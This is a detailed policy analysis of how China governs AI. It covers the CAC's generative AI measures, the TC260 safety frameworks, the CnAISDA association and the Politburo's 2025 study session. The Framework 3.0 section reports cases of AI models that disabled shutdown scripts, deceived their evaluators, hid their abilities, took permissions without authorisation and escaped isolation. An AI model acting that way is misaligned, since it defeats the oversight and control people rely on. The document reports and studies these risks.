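| Scope | Developing or using generative AI products to serve the public in China (Article 2) | Services to the public in China; research, development and use that do not serve the public are exempt (Article 2) |
| Training data | Providers must guarantee that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse (Article 7) | Providers must take effective measures to improve these qualities (Article 7) |
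| Generated content | Must be true and accurate (Article 4) | Providers must take effective measures to make it more accurate and reliable (Article 4) |
| Security assessment and algorithm filing | Required before any service to the public (Article 6) | Required for services that can influence public opinion or mobilise society (Article 17) |
| Banned output | Filter it, and retrain the model within three months to prevent a repeat (Article 15) | Stop and remove it promptly, correct the model and report to regulators; no three-month limit (Article 14) |
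| Real names | Providers must make users give their real identities (Article 9) | No such clause, although other laws still apply |
| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan where no other law sets a penalty (Article 20) | No separate fine; penalties come from existing laws (Article 21) |
| Help for industry | General support for innovation (Article 3) | Adds shared computing power and public platforms for training data (Article 6) |

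The changes to the rules on training data and generated content answered a technical objection. Developers train language models on text from millions of websites and cannot check that all of it is true. The models also invent facts, a problem nobody knew how to solve. The revised rules made compliance possible by requiring developers to take effective measures instead of giving a guarantee.

The CAC gave way on requirements that engineers could not meet but kept its control over political content. Both versions require content to reflect core socialist values and providers to prevent discrimination.

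The changes to the rules are much better documented than who argued for them. There are records of the scholars' roundtables and Baidu's lobbying, but the CAC did not publish a list of the comments it received with its reasons for accepting or rejecting them, so it's hard to attribute particular clauses to particular people. Any competent engineer could have explained why the training-data clause was unworkable. The new promises of computing power and data look more like the work of a ministry interested in growth, and the NDRC, the economic planning ministry, had joined the signatories.

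For loss of control, the most important change is the narrower scope. The measures do not apply while a laboratory trains and tests a very capable model without offering it to the public, and scientists concerned about loss of control worry a good deal about that period. The change therefore left an important part of AGI research outside China's main rule on generative AI, although it was sensible for a rule about chatbots and there is no sign that anyone intended it as a decision about AGI.

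### Loss of control in the AI Safety Governance Framework

TC260 has published a new edition of its AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024. The first was meant to put Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative into practice, according to *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards. The drafters listed loss of control as a possible future risk, alongside ethical problems. Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'*, which draws on Reuters, describes the scenario as advanced AI obtaining resources, replicating itself and seeking power.

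In 2025 the drafters made preventing loss of control one of the Framework's governing principles and called for more consensus on how to deal with it. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* explains that they also introduced a system for grading risks by where people use an AI system, how widely they use it and how intelligent it is.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) treats some forms of loss of control as having already happened. It lists them among the inherent risks of models, alongside false answers and weak safety mechanisms. According to the framework, a model may take permissions and outside resources without authorisation, deceive its evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse instructions. It cites industry reports of models that disabled shutdown scripts to continue a task, concealed their behaviour once they recognised a test, or broke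 out of isolation and entered real external systems while trying to improve their scores.

The preface to the 2026 edition also says that AI already shows a self-accelerating trend, in which models and algorithms optimise and recursively improve themselves. It adds that whether the speed and direction of this progress will exceed people's ability to foresee and control it "needs attention and vigilance" (需要予以关注和警惕). It is striking that a Chinese standards body published this, but the drafters ask only for watchfulness here, while the scientists who met in Beijing in 2024 wanted a ban on AI improving itself without explicit human approval.

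The same document calls promoting AI innovation the "first priority" (第一要务). On the same page, the drafters call for research into shared rules on catastrophic AI risk. Under the next principle, regulators should both tolerate mistakes in new technology and act promptly on threats to human survival. The drafters do not explain how an official should choose when these aims conflict.

The drafters also list loss of control as only one of many risks under *anquan* (safety or security), alongside illegal content, biased data, leaks of personal information and foreign export controls that cut off China's supply of chips. Their passages on deception and shutdown are about technology escaping human control. A commentator in the South Korean outlet OhmyNews therefore draws the contrast too sharply in concluding that Americans fear technology escaping from people while China fears it escaping from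 the order of state and society.

### Who wrote the Framework and what force it has

Sources document well which institutions were involved in the drafting, but not which individuals. The Carnegie Endowment reports that TC260 and the national computer emergency response centre published the 2025 edition, and that its acknowledgements include leading laboratories, universities, Alibaba and Huawei. Lin (2025), in *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management*, says the Chinese government drafted it in collaboration with these kinds of organisation.

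The CAC guided the 2026 edition and TC260 organised the work, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the official notice of its release. The notice names two contributors, the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's own Data and Technology Support Centre. OhmyNews counts 26 organisations in total. Experts therefore had a documented role in drafting, which is the strongest of the four grades of evidence. But two of the leading contributors work closely with the regulator, and nobody outside the process can tell who proposed the sentence on recursive self-improvement.

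The impetus may have come from abroad. On 1 September 2026 Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, warned about frontier models that escape test environments and attack real systems, Outlook India reports. OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed incidents of this kind over the summer. In Sheehan's terms, a real-world event had raised a problem that Chinese experts had been describing for years and already had the vocabulary to discuss.

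The Framework does not bind companies. Wen Yuheng, an AI law scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, agreed that it was guidance and not mandatory law in a state television interview reprinted in 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). He added that regulators could use it to judge companies, and that following it might win a company customers' trust. The Foreign Ministry also spoke of "recommendations" the day after the Framework's release, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026).

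English-language reports can make the document sound more authoritative than it is. China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), for example, says that the Chinese government issued it. The CAC's guidance shows that the regulator was content for these warnings to be published, but not that the Politburo debated them.

### The World Internet Conference reports

Experts have also proposed policy in reports for the World Internet Conference, an organisation that grew out of the annual internet conference in Wuzhen. Zeng Yi and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge lead its AI safety programme. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), which they wrote with colleagues, proposed a system of AI governance centred on the United Nations and criticised technology blockades. The Chinese government already held both positions, so the report is poor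 evidence that experts were influencing officials.

The next report, the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), dated November, is more independent in content. It says there are no rigorous scientific guarantees that superintelligence would remain controllable, and urges developers to be cautious with research that could lead to it until they have established adequate safety. It also discusses systems that keep improving themselves and could advance faster than expected. For severe and irreversible dangers, it recommends tests before deployment, capability thresholds set in advance and a way to shut the system down.

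The contributors include Xue Lan, Zhang Linghan, several CAICT researchers, and staff of Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei and the cybersecurity companies that Zhou Hongyi and Qi Xiangdong run. Some of those listed only supplied comments, so they do not necessarily all support caution about superintelligence. The report also carries a disclaimer that it does not represent the position of any institution or country, which probably made it easier to publish.

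The two reports' effect on policy is hard to see. The 2026 report came out after Framework 3.0, which it cites, so it can't have influenced that edition. It may influence the next edition, since Zeng's team has offered officials specific measures to copy.

### The unfinished AI law

China has been preparing a comprehensive AI law since at least June 2023, when the State Council said it would begin work on a draft for the NPC. Sheehan thought a draft might appear in late 2023 or 2024, but none did. The State Council's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 listed an AI law by name, but the 2025 plan included only legislation for the "healthy development" of AI.

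Scholars filled the gap with their own drafts. Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences led a group that published a model law in August 2023. Its "negative list" would require developers to get a permit for the riskiest kinds of AI, including for research and development. Zhang Linghan and colleagues from several universities and institutes published another draft in March 2024. They proposed extra duties for "critical AI", a category that would include foundation models above certain levels of computing power, size or use.

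Either proposal could cover some dangerous models that the 2023 measures miss. Zhou's permit system would be the stronger control because it would apply before a developer had built anything. Neither draft has official status, though, and both date from a time when the leadership was anxious to catch up with the United States. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* notes that academics were still debating AI governance intensely in 2025, but much of this debate seemed to have limited influence on policy.

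The NPC can act on AI without passing a comprehensive AI law. In October 2025, for example, its standing committee added provisions on AI risk monitoring, assessment and security oversight to the Cybersecurity Law. These provisions are binding but general, and they do not set limits for the most capable models.

### Why guidance has moved faster than law

One reason to use guidance is that it has few drawbacks for the leadership. A law requiring permits for large models could delay the companies that China is relying on to compete with the United States. Guidance that calls for vigilance avoids that delay, and TC260 can revise it the following September if it proves mistaken. Geopolitechs argues that the CAC has deliberately held back from new binding rules and used TC260's annual updates to keep its influence.

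Binding rules also face a practical obstacle, because regulators need a test to determine whether a company has broken them. After the release of Framework 3.0, Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's data centre, said China urgently needed regular professional testing to find poisoned training data and back doors in open-source components, and to check the strength of safety guardrails, according to the state radio report *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (CNR, 2026). Loss of control is harder to test for than any of these, especially if a model can detect that it is being tested.

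This is only a partial explanation, because a government can regulate without settling every technical question first. Zhang and colleagues want Chinese regulators to require "frontier safety policies", in which a developer commits in advance to specific precautions if its model crosses a threshold of dangerous capability. California and New York have passed laws requiring large developers to publish frameworks of this kind. In China, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI proposed one in 2025, with "yellow lines" that would trigger extra safeguards and "red lines" that could stop further development or release. Chinese officials could make something similar compulsory if the leadership wanted it.

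Zhang and colleagues are more hopeful about the leadership's intentions. They infer that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophic risks because the national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. But the list also includes data security, and an AI security incident could be a large cyberattack or fraud. They acknowledge that current regulation mainly targets harmful content and ordinary security problems.

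It is also unclear which body would regulate an AGI laboratory. The CAC's main job is to control online content, and the science ministry, which knows more about research, has played a smaller part in writing the rules. Rivalry between ministries makes this harder to settle.

AI agents may be the first area where guidance becomes binding rules. In May 2026 the CAC, the NDRC and the industry ministry named "operational loss of control" as a risk of agents, and told developers to get better at detecting, blocking and reversing improper behaviour. They did so in "Implementation Opinions", a kind of document that usually sets policy without penalties of its own, though Outlook India calls the requirements rules. Officials have since begun drafting a mandatory national standard on agent safety, which Brian Tse of Concordia AI says would be the first in the world.

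Agents suit the Chinese way of making rules because they are commercial products, they have already caused visible trouble, and regulators can require specific safeguards, such as human approval before a risky action. The standard will cover some of the work that the 2023 measures exempted if it also applies to agents that companies use inside their own laboratories. If it applies only to products on sale, a developer could still use agents to build more capable successors without meeting it.

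## The Politburo study session of 2025 and the AI safety association

A few experts get to speak to the Politburo directly. Several times a year its members meet to study one subject, usually by hearing an expert lecture, and Xi then gives a speech about it. In April 2025 the subject was AI, and Xi said that it brought "unprecedented" risks. Ten weeks earlier, some of the Chinese scientists most worried about loss of control had launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of institutions that they presented as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. These experts may have influenced Xi, as some analysts think, but most of the evidence is that his wording is similar to theirs, and much of that wording is older than the association.

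### How a study session works

Hu Jintao, Xi's predecessor, started the study sessions in December 2002. Hart (2021) counted 151 by June 2021, or about eight a year, in *The CCP's Shifting Priorities*. They usually take place on the day of the Politburo's monthly meeting or the day after.

Politburo members can propose topics from the policy areas they oversee, and Party offices, commissions and policy bodies can submit topics too. The general secretary probably makes the final choice. Xi also chairs many of the commissions that submit topics, as Hart points out, so he can influence the list as well as choose from it.

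The Party's Central Policy Research Office then looks for a lecturer, with help from the relevant ministries. According to Gore's *The Chinese Communist Party Politburo Collective Study Sessions* (2020), the office presumably vets both the lecturer and the lecture. The University of Nottingham's *Collective Study Sessions of the Politburo* describes how, in the early years, lecturers often came from the research institutes of the ministries that oversaw the subject. This gave those ministries some say over what the Politburo heard about their work.

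Lecturers prepare for months. Qin Yaqing, a scholar of foreign affairs who lectured in 2004, spent four months preparing a 45-minute talk and went through several mock seminars. Lecturers may have as many as three dress rehearsals, according to an anonymous article in ChinaTalk. They therefore have little chance of surprising the leaders with an unwelcome opinion.

A study session lasts about two hours. The standard format allows 80 minutes for lectures, 30 for questions and discussion, and 10 for the general secretary's closing remarks. The Center for Strategic Translation notes that lecturers often end with "work recommendations" (工作建议) for the Politburo to consider. Xi tends to talk longer than the format allows. Gore estimates from a published text that Xi's speech at one session in 2015 took close to half an hour.

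Xi also changed who gives the lectures. In Hu's first term, scholars gave all of them, usually two at each session. Xi cut the usual number to one, and in his first term he invited 35 people who were not scholars, many of them officials. Scientists still give the lectures on technology, however. Mei Hong, who has since complained that people promise too much from AI, lectured on big data in 2017, and Gao Wen lectured on AI in 2018.

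Analysts disagree about how much the leaders learn from the study sessions. Takshashila Institution's *High Politics in China* (2026) describes the sessions as a way to obtain experts' input, refine the leaders' thinking and align the Party. Gore thinks that under Xi the sessions have become closer to a "political charade". ChinaTalk's writer similarly argues that officials choose lecturers to present what Xi already expects. If so, an expert would have more influence while officials prepare a session than during the lecture.

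At least one lecturer has claimed that his lecture helped change policy. Zhang Li, who ran a research centre in the education ministry, lectured on education in 2006 and remembered a heated discussion about poverty in rural schools. The government later increased subsidies for poor rural students, and Zhang believed that his lecture had contributed. But this claim relies on his own account and the timing of the increase, and he lectured under Hu Jintao, when the sessions were probably more open.

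### From Xi's remarks to the officials below

Officials are expected to know what Xi says at study sessions and work out what it means for them, even though his speeches are not law. After a 2020 session on intellectual property, for example, the head of China's intellectual property office led senior staff in studying what Xi had said. Ministries also cite these speeches to justify new policies. In June 2021 the industry ministry and the CAC issued guidance on blockchain that referred to Xi's speech at a session 20 months earlier.

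Xi's 2025 remarks on AI spread far beyond the technology ministries. Beijing Institute of Technology (2025) put the readout on its required reading list for staff and students that May. Its optional list included an article by Gao Wen whose stated purpose was to explain Xi's statements on AI. The Party committee at Fujian province's drug regulator also circulated Xi's remarks as study material. Drug regulators have little influence over microchips, so this is evidence of how widely officials must learn the leader's line, but not that they are carrying it out.

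Outsiders have much less to study. A readout gives the topic, the lecturer and selected parts of Xi's remarks, but omits the discussion and usually the lecturer's argument. The full text of Xi's speech may stay private for years. *Qiushi* did not publish one November 2015 speech until August 2020. The NPC's Standing Committee can be more open about its lectures. *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy* translates Tan Tieniu's talk to the committee about AI in full.

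### The April 2025 session

On 25 April 2025 the Politburo held its second study session on AI, under the title of strengthening AI's "development and supervision". The lecturer was Zheng Nanning, a professor at and former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University. The readout records only that he explained the subject and made suggestions for work, and that Politburo members listened and held a discussion.

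Zheng's earlier talks and interviews are a rough guide to what he may have said. He works on computer vision, pattern recognition and robotics, and is especially interested in machines that can cope with an uncertain physical world. According to ChinaTalk, he was already arguing in 2016 that China should pursue basic research and practical applications together. He has also called AI a double-edged sword and asked philosophers and lawyers to help deal with its risks. But one of his long-term goals for the field is to give machines self-awareness and emotions, which would alarm some scientists who fear loss of control.

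Xi spent most of his speech on making China stronger in AI. He said the country had made a great leap but still had weaknesses in basic theory and key technologies. In CSET's translation, *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), he told officials to concentrate on "high-end microchips and foundational software" and to build a system of AI hardware and software that China itself controlled. The newsletter Sinocism took this as more bad news in China for the American chip company Nvidia.

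He then turned to adoption, saying that China had plentiful data, a complete industrial system, many places to use AI and a huge market. He wanted companies to lead in turning research into products. Officials were to help through taxes, government purchasing and intellectual property rules, and schools were to teach AI at every stage. The readout's headline mentions self-reliance and applications but not risk.

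The passage on risk is two sentences long in the translation. Xi said that AI brought "unprecedented" opportunities but also "unprecedented risks and challenges". He asked officials to write laws, policies and ethical rules faster, to build systems for technology monitoring, early warning of risks and emergency response, and to ensure that AI was *anquan* (safe or secure), reliable and controllable.

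In DigiChina's *Forum* on the session, Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI wrote that the leadership had never before called AI's risks "unprecedented". They also found it unusual for such a high-level text to give safety its own paragraph. However, Xi did not name a technology or describe a disaster. Wagner and Zhou thought it plausible that the Politburo had discussed the dangers of the most advanced systems, but could not confirm it.

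Xi may have been thinking partly of political control. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warns that the Party's political goals remain central to its plans for AI, and that some of what the Chinese state means by AI safety is unsafe by the standards of freer societies. But after the Politburo's session on internet governance that November, CSET's translators concluded in *At the 23rd Collective Study Session of the Chinese Communist Party Central* (2025) that Xi saw AI as more of a help than a threat to the Party's control online. This slightly weakens the idea that in April he was mainly worried about online content, but it doesn't show that he was worried about losing control of AI.

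### What had changed since 2018

The previous AI session took place on 31 October 2018, a year after the State Council published its national AI plan. The table compares the two sessions, using the readout in DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) for the earlier one.

| | October 2018 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Lecturer | Gao Wen, Peking University | Zheng Nanning, Xi'an Jiaotong University |
| Official subject | The current state and trends of AI | Strengthening AI development and supervision |
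| Self-reliance | Core AI technologies should be "firmly grasped in our own hands" | The same aim, with chips and foundational software named |
| Adoption | Use in industry, health care, elder care, government and public security | "Strongly oriented toward applications", including in the headline |
| Risks | Analyse and prevent "potential risks" | "Unprecedented" risks; monitoring, early warning and emergency response |
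| Rules | Research the legal and ethical issues, and establish laws and ethical principles | Write and improve them faster |
| Other countries | No passage on cooperation | A paragraph on shared rules and help for developing countries |

Most of the programme was the same as in 2018, when Xi already wanted home-grown technology and widespread use, and used the formula about AI being *anquan*, reliable and controllable. The American chip controls introduced in 2022 probably explain why he became more specific about chips.

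The new material on risk is more interesting because it gives officials something to build. A research project could address "potential risks", but a system for monitoring and emergency response needs an agency, staff and a list of dangers to look for. Xi did not specify any of these. Wagner and Zhou doubted that his words would speed up the drafting of standards much, since the bodies responsible already had detailed work plans. But the planners later used nearly the same three measures in the Five-Year Plan, and the Cybersecurity Law amendment of October 2025 also covers AI risk monitoring, according to AI Safety in China.

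### How CnAISDA began

The idea for the association came from Britain and the United States, which announced the first government AI safety institutes in November 2023, mainly to test advanced models and study their dangers. Chinese scientists then began to think about a counterpart. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) reconstructs what happened next from dozens of interviews and a survey of Chinese documents.

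At a conference in Beijing in June 2024, several Chinese panellists responded enthusiastically when Max Tegmark, an American physicist who campaigns on AI risk, raised the subject. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai set up rival institutes over the following months, and websites appeared claiming to represent a national institute. In September, Zeng Yi showed a slide at the United Nations that mentioned a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network".

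There was also a diplomatic reason to hurry. Nine national governments and the EU founded an international network of safety institutes, which met in San Francisco in November 2024. China was not among the founders, although some Chinese experts attended parts of the meeting. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) attributes China's absence at least partly to its lack of an official institute.

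CnAISDA had its launch on 11 February 2025, alongside the AI Action Summit in Paris. Its eight members are:

- Tsinghua University and Peking University;
- two institutes under the industry ministry, CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID);
- the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, where Zeng Yi works;
- the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute;
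- the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI).

Unlike the network's other members, CCID has done little work on AI. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may provide administrative support, or that officials wanted a member to represent industrial development. The network's Chinese name also puts development before safety, the reverse of the order in its English name.

The network is centred on Tsinghua and uses the university's address and telephone number. Its best-known figures include Andrew Yao, who has warned that people could be "eliminated" if they do nothing about AI, and Xue Lan, who advises the State Council. Its website also lists Zeng Yi and Zhou Bowen as experts.

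Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister now at Tsinghua, is not on that list, but she has been the association's main public advocate. She introduced it in Paris and in the *South China Morning Post*. In the same article she defended open-source models against the Canadian scientist Yoshua Bengio, who fears that releasing powerful ones could lead to catastrophe. She accepted that open-source models might be easier to misuse but argued that openness made problems easier to find. Her position on open source was close to government policy and differed from that of the foreign scientists with whom Yao signs statements.

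### What the association does

CnAISDA mainly represents China in talks with foreign safety institutes, and it also lets its members advise the government jointly. It was not set up to test companies' models. In October 2025 it had no dedicated staff or budget of its own, while Britain's institute had started with £50 million a year and had more than 100 full-time staff by 2025. CnAISDA's website was only in English, which suggests that foreigners were its main audience.

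Some members, including CAICT, BAAI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, have tested models themselves, for risks ranging from output that damages China's image to help with making dangerous chemicals. A network lets the government use these groups without having to choose one as the national champion. It also means that no single body has the job of telling a company that its model is too dangerous to release.

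Fu said that the association had been "established with government support", and an NDRC official has publicly confirmed the backing. Neither statement makes clear whom the association reports to or whether its advice reaches the Politburo.

Singer and colleagues think the government supported CnAISDA mostly because it wanted a place in international discussions. Officials could want that without sharing Yao's fears about extinction. Their support is therefore good evidence that they found these experts useful abroad, but much weaker evidence that they took the experts' advice on domestic policy.

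### Did these experts influence Xi?

ChinaTalk's writer noticed that Xi's request for monitoring and early warning resembled a document CnAISDA had circulated in Paris. The document proposed "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that could cause a catastrophe or threaten humanity's existence. The writer concluded that the thinking of Yao and Xue was "finding resonance at the very top of the Party hierarchy".

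Scott Singer reached a similar view in DigiChina's forum, saying the session indicated that CnAISDA was "gaining meaningful influence". He also traced Xi's description of AI as a public good to the statement that Chinese and Western scientists had signed in Venice in 2024. In the longer paper two months later, he and his co-authors wrote more cautiously that the group "may be influencing" the leadership.

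The early-warning phrase is weaker evidence than it looks in English. The Chinese version of the Paris document calls only for early warning (预警) about systems that could bring catastrophe, and doesn't mention "thresholds". The readout mentions neither existential risk nor a fixed limit, either of which would have been distinctive. The document's next sentence calls for AI that is "safe, controllable, and reliable", which is Xi's own formula from 2018 with two words in a different order, so in that sentence, at least, the experts were borrowing from him.

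Wagner and Zhou also found older official sources for Xi's three measures. Similar mechanisms appear in the 2021 ethics guidelines and in the national emergency plan that the government revised in February 2025. The plan came out in the same month as the Paris launch, so its drafters almost certainly did not get the idea from CnAISDA's document. Monitoring, warning and response are also ordinary terms in Chinese disaster management, so an official who had never heard of the association could easily have used them in a speech about AI.

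This finding makes the association an unlikely source of Xi's sentence, but its members may still have contributed. The 2021 guidelines came from the governance committee that Xue Lan chairs. Xue had also lectured to the Politburo about emergency management in November 2019, according to Gore's list of sessions. If any of CnAISDA's experts did contribute, Xue is the most plausible candidate because he knew about both AI and emergencies. Still, many other people in the Chinese government work on emergencies, and there is no public record that anyone consulted Xue about this speech.

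The scientists in Venice wrote that AI *safety* was a *global* public good, meaning that every country gains when one of them prevents a disaster. Xi said that AI itself could be an *international* public good, and then talked about helping developing countries. ChinaTalk points out that Xinhua's English report mistranslated "international" as "global", which made the two phrases look more alike. ChinaTalk's writer still thinks the scientists' phrase may have influenced Xi's wording. Even if it did, the Party used it to promote the spread of Chinese AI and left out the argument about safety.

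Helen Toner of CSET found it striking that Xi's published remarks did not mention generative AI, language models, agents or AGI. She also noted that Zheng was an "old-school" researcher from outside the areas then booming. If scientists worried about the most advanced models had shaped the session, Xi's remarks would probably have included some reference to those models.

The 2018 readout mentioned deep learning, then the leading method in AI, so officials could have named its successors in 2025 if they had wanted to, even if readouts usually leave out technical detail. Toner was careful not to claim that the leaders were ignorant of recent AI, since regulators were writing rules for it. The omission is better evidence of the message the leaders wanted to send than of what they knew.

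ChinaTalk's writer sees the choice of lecturers more favourably, because both men who have briefed the Politburo on AI have talked about its risks. Gao Wen's main example is a paper on AGI that he co-wrote in 2021, which can't be why the Party chose him three years earlier. Zheng's remark about a double-edged sword is so common that almost any senior scientist might have made it. The writer also argues that lecturers mostly tell Xi what he expects to hear. If so, Xi's choice of Zheng might reveal his existing views but would not show that an expert had changed them.

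The timing also gives little support to the idea that the association influenced the session. If officials needed three or four months to prepare the session, they began before the association's launch in Paris. ChinaTalk suggests that DeepSeek's success in January 2025 prompted them to choose the topic. DeepSeek could also explain why Xi took risk more seriously. Singer and colleagues point out that once Chinese models are among the best, a serious accident might happen first in a Chinese laboratory, and the leadership would have to deal with it.

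Only Zheng's lecture counts as an acknowledged consultation. He had access and made recommendations, but nobody outside has seen them, so they can't be compared with Xi's speech. His lecture is also weak evidence of CnAISDA's influence, because his university is not a member. The association's own experts have no documented role in drafting the speech. The case for their influence depends on timing and on shared wording that is too common to trace. Xi wrote Yao a public letter in 2024, but it praised his scientific work.

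CnAISDA seems unlikely to have been the source of Xi's language in April 2025. More plausibly, Xue, Yao and others had spent years making it respectable for officials to talk about severe risks from AI, and Xi's speechwriters drew on that work without needing any one document. This explanation is hard to prove or disprove. The public evidence supports no stronger claim than Wagner and Zhou's, that the speech "amplifies rather than redirects" existing policy.

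### The association since its launch

In their June 2025 paper, Singer and colleagues proposed the World AI Conference in Shanghai that July as an early test of CnAISDA's domestic influence. They wanted to see how seriously top leaders would engage with the dangers of advanced AI and whether concrete commitments would follow.

The results were modest. The association held well-attended panels where Chinese and foreign experts discussed topics such as how countries could verify an AI agreement. It also reissued the voluntary safety promises that 17 companies had signed the previous December, with slightly more emphasis on the most serious risks. DeepSeek had signed the original version but was missing from the new one. Premier Li Qiang supported a new world organisation for AI cooperation in his conference speech, as part of a policy centred on spreading the technology.

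That October, the same three researchers published their overall assessment, *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, in AI Frontiers (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025). They found real progress in research by CnAISDA's members. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, for example, had tested models for strategic deception and other severe risks, partly with software from Britain's safety institute. But they judged that CnAISDA itself had taken "little substantive action", and that safety remained a lower priority for China than development and growth. Many observers had expected the Party's 2024 promise of an AI supervision system to produce a body that tested advanced models, but CnAISDA was closer to a platform for talking to foreigners.

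This verdict carries some weight because it comes from people who think the association matters and had earlier been fairly hopeful about its influence. If CnAISDA took on more work inside China, they would count that as stronger evidence that the leadership was concerned about advanced AI, which would suggest their verdict was wrong.

By July 2026 there were some signs of movement in that direction. At that year's World AI Conference, CnAISDA organised a closed-door meeting on testing and standards for more than 70 people, including conference delegates from Britain, the United States and India. According to the Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue* (2026), Yao named misuse, loss of control over long tasks and "cognitive erosion" as the main risks of advanced AI. He also presented his Tsinghua team's work on automated testing. Xue spoke about measuring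 countries' AI capabilities, and a researcher from Shanghai presented a scale for grading how well an organisation manages AI safety.

The association now says it will advance research on testing and help develop standards, which is more than it promised in Paris. But the research at the meeting came from Tsinghua and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. In its account, the institute does not mention the association having its own testing staff or the power to examine a company's model before release.

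## Ministries, companies and local governments

China would probably be pushing AI adoption hard even if no scientist had advised it. Ministries compete for authority and money, companies want chips and customers, and provincial leaders want promotion. When these groups ask for caution, they usually do so for reasons other than loss of control.

### What the ministries want

In *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, Sheehan describes what each agency does and warns that outsiders find the rivalries between them very hard to understand. The table draws mainly on his guide. The agencies don't publicly rank their aims, so the middle column is a judgement based on their duties and actions.

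| Agency | What it mainly wants | What it can use |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | Control over online content; more recently, protection from cyberattacks, psychological harm and misbehaving agents | Binding rules, compulsory registration, tests before release |
| National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) | Economic growth through wide use of AI | Funding, computing and data projects, leadership of AI Plus |
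| Ministry of Science and Technology | Stronger research and less dependence on foreign technology | Research money, long-term plans, advice to top leaders |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | AI in factories and telecoms networks | Standards, testing, certification, ethics-review rules |
| Ministry of State Security | Protection from hostile uses of AI | Intelligence work, tests for cyber vulnerabilities, public warnings |

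The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) can keep a product off the market. Developers filed 238 generative AI services with it in 2024, up from 64 the year before, according to the Carnegie Endowment, and its staff checked how models answered politically sensitive questions. The CAC is also close to the top leadership, because it doubles as the office of a Party commission that Xi used to chair and his chief of staff, Cai Qi, now chairs.

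After ChatGPT's release, the leadership apparently asked the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) to coordinate AI policy across the ministries. It never announced this, and Sheehan could not establish how the coordination works or how effective it is. The NDRC's growing role also showed in attempts to have officials assess how new regulations would affect the economy and business confidence. Under such a system, even if a scholar persuaded the Cyberspace Administration of China to write a strict rule, the rule would still have to get past officials responsible for economic growth.

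The science ministry has moved closer to the leadership but lost influence over regulation. Since 2023 it has housed the office of a Party commission on science and technology chaired by Ding Xuexiang, a member of the Politburo Standing Committee. The ministry led the early push for compulsory ethics reviews in sensitive research, including AI, but the industry ministry took over when officials turned the idea into a regulation. CnTechPost's *China tightens AI oversight with new ethics review and service rules* (2026) reports that the industry ministry and nine other departments issued trial measures requiring expert review of high-risk AI activities.

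Ethics reviews could give experts real power over individual projects, though not over national policy. In August 2026 Xin Guobin, a vice-minister of industry, said that several cities were starting to carry them out, according to *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026). He also said that AI was now used across the whole industrial chain, from research to maintenance, which is closer to his ministry's purpose than ethics reviews are.

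The Ministry of State Security worries mostly about what enemies could do with AI. In 2025 it warned that "poisoned data", or tampered training data, could mislead public opinion, Fu notes. In September 2026 its minister, Chen Yixin, wrote that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure, Outlook India reports. Chen called for stronger AI *anquan* (safety or security). An official with his fears could easily conclude that China needs more powerful models of its own.

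### Who should control data

Two agencies had different priorities in one documented case, the control of data. Until 2023 the CAC led data policy and focused on regulation. That year the government created the National Data Administration under the NDRC to make data more useful to the economy, and the new body took over some of the CAC's powers. Its first director came from the CAC, which Sheehan thinks may have been a political compromise.

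The transfer of powers matters for AI because developers need data to train their models. An agency that takes the blame for leaks and banned content has good reason to restrict data, while one responsible for growth has good reason to share it. The leadership gave growth more priority in the same year that the CAC softened its generative AI rules after scholars and companies objected. There is a record of the transfer, but not of the arguments officials made for and against it.

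Sheehan heard that in 2024, before officials settled on CnAISDA, parts of the bureaucracy were also competing to control a future AI safety institute. He also heard that CnAISDA comes under the NDRC, the ministry in charge of spreading AI through the economy.

### Executives' meetings with leaders

On 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released its R1 model, the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, spoke at an afternoon symposium where Li Qiang collected opinions on his draft Government Work Report. The other eight speakers included two bankers, two robotics specialists and a champion gymnast. Liang was the only speaker from a company that builds large language models, according to Geopolitechs.

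Nobody has published what Liang asked for, if anything. The official readout combines the nine speeches into praise for the previous year's work and unspecified suggestions. *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng joins premier's roundtable* (2025), published by the government of Hangzhou, where his company is based, adds only that he shared his insights into the AI industry. The Work Report promoted AI Plus again in March, but the slogan had already appeared in the 2024 report, before the roundtable.

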